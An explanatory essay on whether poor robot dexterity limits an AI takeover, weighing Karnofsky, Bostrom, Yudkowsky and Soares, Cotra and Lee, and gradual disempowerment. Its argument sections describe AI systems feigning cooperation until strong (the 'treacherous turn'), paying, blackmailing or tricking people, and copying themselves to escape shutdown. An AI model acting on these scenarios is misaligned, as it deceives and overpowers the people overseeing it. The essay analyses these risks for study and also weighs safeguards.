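# Is physical dexterity a bottleneck for AI takeover?

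## What the question means and what a robot needs to use its hands

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the most important decisions, against the wishes of the people they displace. AI safety researchers mostly discuss whether AI would be intelligent enough to do this, for example by out-planning the people in its way. Takeover may also depend on dexterity, the ability to grasp, move and use objects precisely, with the right force, under varied conditions. Present robots are much less dexterous than a competent electrician, so some people conclude that AI could not take over, however intelligent it became.

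### The objection and the three claims inside it

AI models run on chips in data centres, which people maintain by hand. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes server racks with less than a millimetre between cables, where technicians still commonly handle installation and replacement. The electricity comes over a grid that line workers climb poles to repair. *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains*, from the energy investor's newsletter Steel For Fuel, relays a utility executive's complaint that his state had no more trained line workers to hire. The chips are made in factories full of machines that are hard to keep running, and the factories depend on materials from mines.

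In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that much of the physical work AI depends on is scattered (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Somebody has to crawl under a building to connect a fibre, and a mine in Chile needs a person at that mine. A robot that does 99% of such a job still needs a person on hand for the rest. Cotra expects machines to replace these workers far sooner than Lee does, but she guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count them. If her guess is even roughly right, an AI that killed those people, or merely lost their cooperation, would stop running soon after a pump or other essential equipment failed.

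That is a strong argument, but it combines three claims. The seizure claim is that AI needs dexterity to take power. The survival claim is that AI needs it to keep itself running without people. The expansion claim is that AI needs it to grow quickly by adding chips, power stations and robots. Evidence for one may have little bearing on another. For example, officers who stage a coup rely on the existing power station staff to keep working. So the world's dependence on line workers supports the survival claim but doesn't settle the seizure claim.

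Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Machines that only kept existing equipment running would survive without meeting this standard. She treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to drive humanity extinct, which is a narrower event than a takeover.

The word "bottleneck" is ambiguous because it can mean a strict requirement, a delay or a cost. Suppose a family is moving into a fourth-floor flat and the lift is broken. If the piano won't fit up the stairs, a working lift is a strict requirement. If everything fits but the move takes two days instead of one, the broken lift causes a delay. If the family hires two more movers and finishes on time, the broken lift only adds a cost.

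Writers on AI and robots do not always make clear which of these they mean. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, an essay on automating heavy industry, concludes that robots are probably not the bottleneck. It also predicts that a shortage of robot bodies will slow growth by several years, but sets that delay aside to ask whether engineers would know what to build. Both claims can be true, because a delay of a few years may matter little in a forecast of economic growth even if it matters enormously to people trying to regain control of an AI system.

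### Three ways for an AI to act on the world

An AI without a robot can still move things. It can send commands to machines already connected to a network, such as pumps, cranes or driverless haul trucks. It can also act through people, whom it might pay, persuade, deceive or threaten. Cotra and Lee discuss a version of this called AI-directed labour, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. The remaining option is robots, which here means machines with their own sensors and motors that can handle objects.

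*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* roughly estimates how much work falls into each category. It takes American job data, narrows the economy to what would be needed to build more chips and robots, and sorts the tasks by the abilities they require. More than half of the work either disappears or could be done remotely. Operating vehicles and machines accounts for 6%, and reading instruments or inspecting things for 8%. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual skill.

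The author devised these categories. A category's share of labour is also a poor measure of its importance, since a plant may stop if it has every worker it needs except the one who can free a jammed valve.

### Joints, motors and fingers

Roboticists call handling objects "manipulation", as distinct from moving around. A robot arm is a chain of rigid pieces connected by joints. An actuator, usually an electric motor with a gearbox, moves each joint as a muscle would. Each independent way of moving is called a degree of freedom. A loose object has six, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm needs at least six to bring a plug to any position at any angle. The human arm has seven, and the extra one lets a person swing the elbow around an obstacle while keeping the hand still.

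Counts of the human hand's degrees of freedom depend on which movements are included. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) gives at least 20, four per finger, or 24 with the slight folding of the palm. *Model-based Deep Hand Pose Estimation* (2016) uses 26, but six of those only describe where the palm is and which way it faces. *Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation* reaches 28 by adding movements around the wrist. The popular figure of about 27 is one of these broader counts.

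The joints of the hand don't move independently. Bending one finger tends to move its neighbours too, as Fabisch and colleagues explain, so the hand has far fewer useful poses than the 10<sup>27</sup> that Steel For Fuel calculates by allowing each of 27 joints ten positions.

Robot makers use the same fact. A common type of hand has twelve moving joints, but only six are driven independently, and rods couple the rest. For this reason, Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, distinguishes total degrees of freedom from active (independently driven) ones, and reports that leading designs are converging on 20 to 22 active degrees of freedom.

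Finding room for that many motors is hard. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that electric motors scale down badly. Motors small enough to fit inside fingers run hot and produce little force. Designers can instead put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, much as the human body does. But tendons rub, stretch and go slack, which makes it harder for the controller to track the fingertip's position.

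Most working robots avoid the problem by doing without humanlike fingers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the dominant robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, two stiff fingers that move together and apart, and that suction cups are common for packages. These simple hands are less limiting than they look, because many human grasps need only the thumb and something for it to press against. They are more limiting in cramped places. In their cable experiments, He and colleagues kept the neighbouring ports empty because their two-finger gripper could not work cleanly among tightly packed connectors.

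### Sight, touch and force

A robot can use cameras to see roughly where things are, but they are much less useful for judging how hard it is squeezing. Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, and others detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, in time for the person to tighten their grip. People also have proprioception, a sense of where their limbs are and how hard their muscles are pulling.

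Sensors that measure the angle of each joint give robots a fair substitute for proprioception. Many robots also have a force sensor at the wrist, which measures the overall push and twist on the hand but can't show which finger is slipping. Touch is the weak point. Inference Magazine compares the human hand's 17,000 receptors with two robot hands that have 17 and 94 touch sensors. Brooks considers this gap close to fatal for today's humanoid robots, because developers can't train a machine on sensations they can't record. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* accepts that the gap exists but doubts that it matters so much, since people with split-hook prostheses, which have essentially no sense of touch, farm and weld. Human brains direct those hooks, however, so the example is better evidence of what a simple hand could do than of what a robot can do now.

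### The policy, and how people train it

A robot needs a program that uses sensor readings to choose its next action. Roboticists call this program a policy, and it is usually a trained neural network. One common way to train it is imitation, in which a person guides the robot through a task many times and the network learns to reproduce the movements.

Driving a robot from a distance in this way is called teleoperation, and it can also be used to test the robot's body. Cotra asks whether humanoid robots are of little use because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". If a human operator can load a dishwasher through a robot, the body is good enough for that job and the robot lacks only a policy that can do it. A reader commenting on the article in Inference Magazine argues that people learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot within hours, so a sufficiently capable AI could too, without waiting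 for robotics research.

Success in this test is stronger evidence about the robot's body than failure is. Operators get little or no sense of touch through the machine, so a failure may come from the connection between person and robot. But success at a slow household chore doesn't show that the same body could survive a year of heavy repair work.

### Plugging in a cable

Engineers at the chipmaker Analog Devices (He and colleagues) built two systems for inserting connectors, which together cover most of the ways robots do this work. In the older system, people designed each step separately. The arm carried a camera and a force sensor at its wrist. Software found the test board using printed markers, then compared a depth image taken from above with a drawing of the connectors to list likely sockets. The arm circled for a closer look up to five times to refine its estimate. Vision networks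 picked out the connector, measured depth and fitted a three-dimensional model to the scene to find the connector's position and tilt.

The software then calculated which joint angles would hold the plug directly above the socket, and planned a path. With the plug nearly in place, it compared the plug's clip with the matching latch in the camera image and nudged the arm until they lined up. Then the arm pushed down. If the forces at the wrist showed that the plug had not gone in, the arm moved it in a spiral, guided by the force readings, until it went in.

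The procedure assumed that the connector already hung within 5 cm of its socket, at an angle the gripper could handle. Changes in lighting disrupted it, and even a similar connector with a different number of contacts required recalibrating and reprogramming.

Their newer system uses learned policies for the delicate parts. It has to unplug a fibre-optic connector, wipe it clean and plug it back in. An operator supplies about 100 demonstrations of each phase. The network takes in camera images and joint angles, plus the force at the wrist during insertion, and predicts the next fifteen steps, about one second of movement. The arm carries out the first three, which take a fifth of a second, while the network makes a new prediction from fresh images. If those images show the plug drifting to the left of the socket, the new prediction corrects the path.

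Software blends the overlapping predictions, giving older ones less weight, and smooths the result into 50 commands a second. A controller that lets the arm yield a little on contact turns those into 1,000 motor updates a second.

The last few millimetres of inserting a plug are the awkward part, because the gripper and the plug tend to hide the socket. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* says that automation will plausibly lag longest in this kind of work, which is done by feel rather than by sight.

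### Models that take instructions

Each of those cable policies does one job. A vision-language-action model is more general. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the grey cable in the top port", and produces robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines these models as ones that generate control commands directly, which rules out systems that only choose from ready-made skills. But the commands don't have to control each motor. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing these models, describes how the model can specify where the hand should go and leave the robot's own controller to work out the joint movements.

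General-purpose AI models that write text and code can also operate robots. They do this through a harness, which is software that passes camera images to the model and turns its replies into commands for the robot. Large models are often too slow to make split-second corrections, so engineers increasingly have a large model decide what to do and a faster controller handle physical contact with objects.

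Whichever kind of model controls the robot, much depends on transfer, which means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. For example, a policy transfers if it learned to work on one manufacturer's rack and can also handle another's. Transferring to a different robot is even harder. Pei lists what can differ between two robot hands, or between a human hand in a training video and the robot meant to copy it: the shape of the hand, the meaning of each command, what the sensors detect, the strength and friction of the joints, and the timing. Repair work depends heavily on transfer because breakdowns seldom repeat exactly.

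### Moravec's paradox

Computers were better than people at arithmetic decades before robots could reliably pick up a cup. Many intellectual tasks are easier for machines than the perception and movement of a small child, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. His best-known statement of it dates from 1988, but he had already set out the reasoning in *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984). He was trying to explain why a computer that could add a million large numbers in a second needed five hours to drive a robot cart across a room.

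Part of his answer was that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for about a billion years, whereas deliberate high-level thought is a cultural invention a few thousand years old. Brains are therefore very efficient at seeing and moving but inefficient at deliberate thought, so a machine can easily beat people at the latter. The rest of his answer was that computers were too weak. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take a machine a million times more powerful than the medium-sized computers of the day. But he expected the gap to close fairly soon. At the rate computers were improving, he thought such a machine was about twenty years off, and fair competence in movement and perception less than ten.

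The gap did not close on that schedule, and a lack of computing power no longer explains why. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain has roughly the processing power of a single modern AI chip. He attributes the brain's advantage mainly to its learning methods, which evolution had reason to perfect only for skills that were both ancient and important to survival. A skill's age is not enough by itself, since animals have communicated for a very long time and computers still do it faster. If he is right, plumbers and surgeons should be automated later than programmers.

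Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts the general rule that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that researchers take little interest in problems that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. Leaving those problems out makes the inverse relation appear almost automatically. This criticism weakens the paradox as a forecast, though it doesn't change what robot hands can do today. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of something computers could not do until deep learning transformed the field in about 2012.

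## Arguments about whether taking power requires hands

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on robot safety, write that digital AI "acts on the physical world only through human hands". That is a slight exaggeration, since software already runs pumps and cranes. But most people who think a bodiless AI could take power would accept something close to it. They claim that an AI could get people or machines to do the physical work it needs done, and the disagreement is mostly about how it would do so and whether people could stop it.

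### A workforce that can act only through the internet

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one of the clearest versions of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asks whether AI systems would win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they might. By winning he means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is more than a takeover requires. He assumes each AI can do only what a skilled person could do from a computer, so his argument doesn't rely on superhuman intelligence.

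Karnofsky starts by noting that training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that has just trained one has enough chips to run a great many copies. He supposes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that one copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which is about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

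Karnofsky adapted these figures from a forecast by Cotra, choosing a version in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. The figures are assumptions, and the estimated number of workers is proportional to the computation assumed for training. With a thousandth of that computation, the estimate falls to about 300,000 workers, the size of a very large company rather than a nation.

The copies then earn money and use it to rent more chips. They obtain computers that people can't or won't switch off, perhaps with the help of human allies, and accumulate equipment and weapons until they can overpower everyone else. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies cooperate with one another throughout, and he told a reader that he sees no clear answer to whether different AI systems would share goals.

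He compares the AIs to a highly skilled population on another planet, about as numerous as humanity and growing fast, that tries to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about that and should therefore worry about a large population of AIs too.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks something without a body must be harmless. But the people on the other planet would have their own food and electricity, while the AIs would be running in buildings on Earth that people own, power and can enter. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs but doubts it would stop them. His last step also needs hands, because somebody or something has to build the equipment. So he has argued that a big enough remote workforce could acquire hands, not that it could manage without them.

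### From intelligence to physical reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that AI could take over in *Superintelligence* (2014). A university outline, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, breaks the argument into premises. Intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent system might have almost any goal. More resources would probably help it achieve that goal, whatever it is. An early superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Someone who doubts that AI could take over without hands can accept all of this except the claim that it would have the physical means.

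*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists the six skills his argument relies on: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. None of these is manual, but the AI would combine them to act in the physical world, using money and persuasion to recruit people and research to produce new machines. Bostrom imagines it preparing in secret while pretending to be friendly, before acting openly.

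However, he counts a skill as a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that was better than everyone else put together at persuading people and earning money would have little trouble getting people to do physical work for it. The argument depends largely on this definition, which leaves open whether any AI would become that capable.

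Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but without enormous power over them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, responded in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than he makes, such as that intelligence brings omnipotence. That objection is fair, but Davis's elephant comparison doesn't depend on Bostrom having claimed omnipotence.

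Lacking hands may be part of the reason elephants never took power. Dolphins are also clever but have no hands, and they have never built anything. Unlike these animals, though, an AI can email people and ask them to do physical work.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people into helping, or just ask them (*How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*). It could also do anything a remote worker can. It could take control of robots, whose software they think is worse than their hardware, and AI companies might hand over whole fleets of robots without being tricked.

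Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are real but modest. A language model once caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew a chatbot that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back. But going to a parade takes an evening, and the users wanted the return of a product they liked. Neither case shows that people would run serious risks for an AI, or work for it for years. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. This is better evidence, because the bosses' subordinates did take such risks. But a crime boss usually has an organisation before he goes to prison, and his men know that its other members will punish them if they stop obeying.

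A review in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, treats whether an AI revolt would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open.

### Rulers seldom use their own hands

*Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of replies to sceptics, attributes to Karl von Wendt the argument that if an AI could not change the world much without a body, then neither could a dictator, who can't invade a country on his own. The argument is right about dictators, since even a frail man of eighty can command an army, regardless of his dexterity.

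A ruler does need soldiers to obey him. Each soldier obeys partly because he expects the others to, and a new ruler normally inherits that expectation with the job or wins it by force. An AI would have to create it from nothing or work through someone who already had it, such as a president who had come to rely on its advice. Von Wendt's argument therefore refutes the idea that an AI needs dexterous hands of its own to seize power, but the AI would still need other people's hands.

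### Handing over decisions while people do the manual work

People might also give up control without any revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither can run without human labour and thought. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%.

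As AI replaces people, both of these weaken, even if no AI plans or wants it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

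Most of an AI takeover could happen while robots were still clumsy. AI systems could choose investments, hire staff and draft laws while people were still paid to lay cables. Manual work is already separate from control in construction, where bricklayers generally carry out plans made by others.

But clumsy robots would also weaken the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, which depends on economies and states needing people less. People who still repair the grid can strike. They also earn wages and pay taxes, so a government has reasons to keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities. Being indispensable as a manual worker looks like good protection against absolute disempowerment, but it is much weaker protection against relative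 disempowerment, since many indispensable workers have had little say in how their countries were run.

Gradually handing decisions to AI systems is delegation as long as people remain happy with what the systems decide. It becomes a takeover when people want the decisions back and can't get them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would object much sooner. He complains that in gradual scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. He also expects countries with different laws and institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

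Kulveit and colleagues respond to both points by arguing that countries that hold back may become poorer and weaker than those that don't, and that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička accepts that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt AI. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on AI and who defend it against everyone else. Such a bloc could provide many people to do physical work for AI.

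The answer about suppressing unrest is incomplete because stopping a riot, unlike predicting one, takes police officers or machines that can do their job. If robots are still clumsy, the government needs the officers to stay loyal.

### Cutting the power

The simplest objection is that people can switch the machines off. In a 1951 broadcast that Wilks (2019) quotes, Alan Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Davis describes how engineers could put a device inside each robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a signal. Since people build the machine, they can make sure that it never learns how the device works. People also have a physical advantage, because an AI can't stop a technician from opening a circuit breaker unless it has somebody or something in the room.

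One reply is that people would not know they needed to. Bostrom calls this problem the "treacherous turn", in a passage that also appears as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A weak AI that misbehaves gets shut down, so an AI with bad intentions might cooperate until it was strong enough to win. Meanwhile, after years of good results, people would come to believe that smarter systems are safer. The AI might even malfunction in a way that led engineers to trust its successor more, and let people terminate it.

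This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on warning signs. It also means that good behaviour is almost no evidence of what an AI intends, so people can't check Bostrom's claim just by watching. Secrecy gives an AI time but doesn't secure its electricity supply, so the AI still has to use that time to get something that would survive a shutdown, such as allies or copies of itself elsewhere.

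The more practical difficulty is that Davis's device stops only the machine that contains it, not a copy on someone else's computers. He concedes that a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence that controls its own off switch, and he would accept rules that halted research far short of human-level AI.

People also have to be willing to turn the AI off. If hospitals and payment systems ran on the same AI, turning it off would immediately hurt a lot of people, and officials might hesitate until they were certain it was necessary. So people's ability to turn an AI off is a real obstacle to a takeover, but a much bigger one for an AI that runs in a single building than for one that half the economy depends on.

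### Guarding machines and refusing orders

Davis also suggests keeping AI away from anything with great physical power. Under this proposal, conventional programs that people understand well would control the power grid and nuclear weapons, and guards would protect both from AI much as they already do from human saboteurs.

Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports Bostrom's view that developers might withhold internet access or "physical manipulators such as robotic arms" from an AI. He thinks this could help as a safeguard in the early stages, but he doesn't expect it to last, because the AI could trick the people guarding it. He writes that "human beings are not secure systems", as quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*

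The AI might not need to trick anyone if people gave it the machines anyway. Some researchers expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these researchers are looking only at the most cautious organisations. It cites a company that released an untested update to a chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took the chatbot down, then redeployed it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

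This example involves a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about the people who run power stations. But a takeover might require only that some owners of useful machines be careless. Armies, which already use armed drones, are under particular pressure to automate before their enemies do.

An AI that acts through human helpers can lose them, because workers can walk out, guards can change sides and accomplices can talk to the police. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders.

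The usual reply is that refusing to help an AI works only if enough people refuse together, and that they must first realise what they are part of. A builder working for an AI might think it is an ordinary client. This is plausible early in a plan, when each job looks innocent, but much less plausible once the AI is openly giving orders to governments. By then it would need hired or coerced helpers who stayed loyal.

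A takeover also has to last, and dexterity matters more for keeping power than for seizing it. An AI could perhaps seize power through people who didn't understand what they were doing, but to keep it, the AI would need either their continued cooperation or machines that could replace them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that superintelligent AI would at some point be limited by its inability to affect the physical world directly. He expects it to use paid workers at first and then build a robot economy, which would lead to takeover and human extinction. So even Kokotajlo, who thinks takeover is the default outcome, expects robots to come first. But he expects the robot economy to take only months to build, so in his forecast the shortage of robots delays takeover only briefly.

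### Molecular machines as a shortcut

Robots' clumsiness would hardly matter if an AI could make microscopic machines that built whatever it needed. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not need robots if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Living cells already contain machinery that assembles proteins from genetic instructions. On this view, an AI that understood this machinery well enough could design something more versatile and have people make the first examples.

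Scientists have argued about whether such machines are possible. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that the machines would need tiny fingers, which would themselves be made of atoms and so be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, and that the ribosome, which assembles proteins in every cell, shows that molecular assembly works. Smalley answered that biological machinery needs water, which limits what it can make.

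Drexler's ribosome is a good reply to anyone who says that molecular machines can't exist. But to take over by this route, an AI would have to invent a new and far more capable kind quickly, with few failed experiments. Davis objects to this sort of step when he complains that Bostrom's superintelligence acquires vast technological ability in a very short time simply because it is superintelligent. Laboratories also rely on people working with their hands, so an AI taking this route would need fewer hands, but still some.

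Defenders can reply that no particular technology matters. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed the book, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present their takeover story as one example and admit that nobody can know the details. Similarly, a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but the chess player knows that the grandmaster has pieces. The dispute is over whether an AI with few hands would have the means to win, and citing an invention that nobody can describe doesn't help to settle it.

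### Which premises evidence could test

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, such as whether a gradual handover counts as a takeover and how much power Bostrom's "superpowers" give an AI. Most of the other premises are empirical claims.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Large numbers of AI copies could do skilled remote work | Success rates on long, real jobs, and the number of copies that existing chips can run |
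| AI systems would cooperate against people | Controlled experiments in which they have something to gain by it |
| People would do costly or risky work for an AI | Trials with paid workers, and the history of hired and coerced helpers |
| People could not shut an AI down in time | Drills that measure how long operators take to find and stop every copy, and which services fail |
| People would give AI control of dangerous machines | Counts of the weapons, robots and power systems that AI controls, including those with careless owners |
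| An AI could invent molecular machines with few experiments | Comparisons of AI designs with laboratory results, counting the failures |
| Decisions could pass to AI while people did the manual work | Measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends unsupervised |

Shutdown drills are probably the easiest of these, since the companies that run data centres could hold them now. Testing what people would do for an AI is much harder. Researchers can't ethically ask anyone to risk prison or death, and the cases that matter most for a seizure of power involve those risks. Many people in history have taken such risks, but on orders from other people.

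## Arguments about whether AI could keep itself running without people

An AI that took power through hired or deceived people would still need people to repair power lines and replace broken servers. It might try to use its own machines for this work instead, and Ajeya Cotra has described in concrete terms what that would take.

### What counts as self-sufficient

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that AIs would reach if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely without people, starting from the chips, factories, power plants and robots they already have. She proposes it partly because the term "artificial general intelligence" has become so vague that some people think AGI has already arrived.

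Even to stay switched on, AIs would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power equipment, chips and buildings. To multiply, the AIs could begin by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but they would eventually need new chips, and therefore mines and factories. To keep multiplying until they hit physical limits, they would have to find new materials and energy sources and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science far beyond what people know.

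The definition also depends on what people have let AI do. Suppose an AI is clever enough to maintain a power plant through robots, but human crews still do the work and nobody has built the robots. If the crews died, the AI might not get robots to the plant in time. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short because she thinks AI companies and chipmakers will hurry to automate their own work. She thinks regulation, culture and physical obstacles will delay them by no more than a couple of years, though she calls this an open research problem.

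Cotra ties self-sufficiency to extinction rather than to takeover in general because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, but AIs might control the world while people still did the essential physical jobs. Even for extinction, the condition applies only to an AI that wants to survive. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI without robots could kill everybody and itself.

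### From quartz to a working data centre

Miners dig up quartz, refiners turn it into very pure silicon, and furnaces melt the silicon and grow it into large crystals, which saws slice into wafers. Chips, cables and transformers also need metals, often from other continents. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that prices for many of these metals have spiked and that importing regions are seeking alliances with resource-rich countries in Africa and Latin America. Heavy machines do most of the digging in a modern mine, but people still change their tyres, hoses and worn cutting teeth.

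The wafers then go to a chip factory. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, but most leave the manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan, which works at scales approaching single atoms. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, production involves many interdependent steps and expands only as fast as the slowest one. Lee, in conversation with Cotra, guesses that machines already do most of the routine work inside these factories. People remain because a machine sometimes breaks down and somebody has to know how to fix that particular one.

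Finished chips need electricity and cooling. Large data centres can use millions of gallons of water a day, and the IMF notes that the power plants supplying them consume far more water. An AI running without people would therefore depend on pumps, valves and pipes outside its data centres, as well as on the electricity grid.

Parts inside the data centre fail all the time. Microsoft Research says the usual method of repair needs many technicians and takes hours to days. It is developing robots that clean and install optical fibres and handle transceivers, the small plug-in units that send data along the fibres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes similar trials at Meta, where robots swap network cables, restart servers and push loose components back into place.

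tbreak reports that two-armed robots have worked on cabling at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than technicians, have trouble with cables on the floor, and need people to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. One worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of some workloads. Techstrong IT reports that other robots at Meta already move server racks and track stock, but that the ones on trial need human supervision. A cabling robot that can't get through doors would be little use in a building without people.

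Between all these places there are ships, trucks and warehouses. A driverless truck still needs somebody to unload it.

Losing these links would affect the AI at different speeds. Without electricity it would stop at once, but the closure of the quartz mines might not affect it for years, because it would still have the chips it started with. In its first year alone, an AI would mainly need power, cooling and repairs. The mines and chip factories would matter later, as its equipment wore out. But its robots would be wearing out too, and their motors, gearboxes, batteries and sensors all have their own supply chains.

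### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and might be within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

The disagreement is only partly about robots' hands. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are far worse than people at handling objects, but that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could probably do most tasks, perhaps after somebody had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He puts great weight on durability. A human body can work for decades, he says, while a prototype robot costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. He argues that nobody will find a robot worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

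Bodies also repair themselves, and Lee doubts that anyone knows how to make steel and plastic do the same. He compares this to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch.

An AI concerned with survival might not care whether a robot was worth buying, but it would still face a version of Lee's problem. Suppose each robot works for 100 hours before it breaks, and other robots then spend 20 hours fixing it. Repairs take up a fifth of the robots' working time, leaving the rest for other work. If each repair takes more than 100 hours, including the time spent making spare parts, the robots can't keep up with repairs, however many robots there are. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how durability can be a strict requirement for survival, and not just a factor in whether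 a robot is worth buying. A robot that breaks often may still be good enough if it is quick to fix.

Lee's other main argument is that automation leaves odd jobs for people. For most tasks, he says, a simple machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90% of the work if a person sets the box of parts down next to it. Companies therefore have good reason to automate most of a job and pay somebody to do the rest. This could go on for a long time without producing any site that runs without people. Meta's robots waiting at closed doors fit this pattern. Lee also expects it to take another ten to twenty years after a good prototype exists to fill the world with affordable copies. He bases this partly on delivery robots and driverless cars, which spread more slowly than he had expected.

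Cotra thinks the larger gap is in the software that controls robots. Factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots. If she is right, better software could make them useful without better hardware.

She expects physical work to follow the same course as intellectual work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess using separate methods. Then developers trained models on a very broad range of text, and the models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. Similarly broad training in physical tasks might produce robots that can attempt a job they have never seen, do it badly and improve by trial and error. Nobody would then have to build a separate machine for each of Lee's scattered odd jobs.

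The comparison with text has a weakness, because developers could train language models on a vast amount of existing writing, but there is no similar store of recorded touch. Cotra is also somewhat uncertain about the hardware. She would like to know whether anybody could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, since that would show whether good hands are beyond present engineering or just unprofitable.

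Better software also wouldn't stop an elbow motor from wearing out, although it might let another robot replace the motor. Most of what Cotra says about control therefore doesn't refute Lee's argument about durability. His argument about odd jobs is easier to challenge, because it assumes that general-purpose robots will continue to cost more than they're worth.

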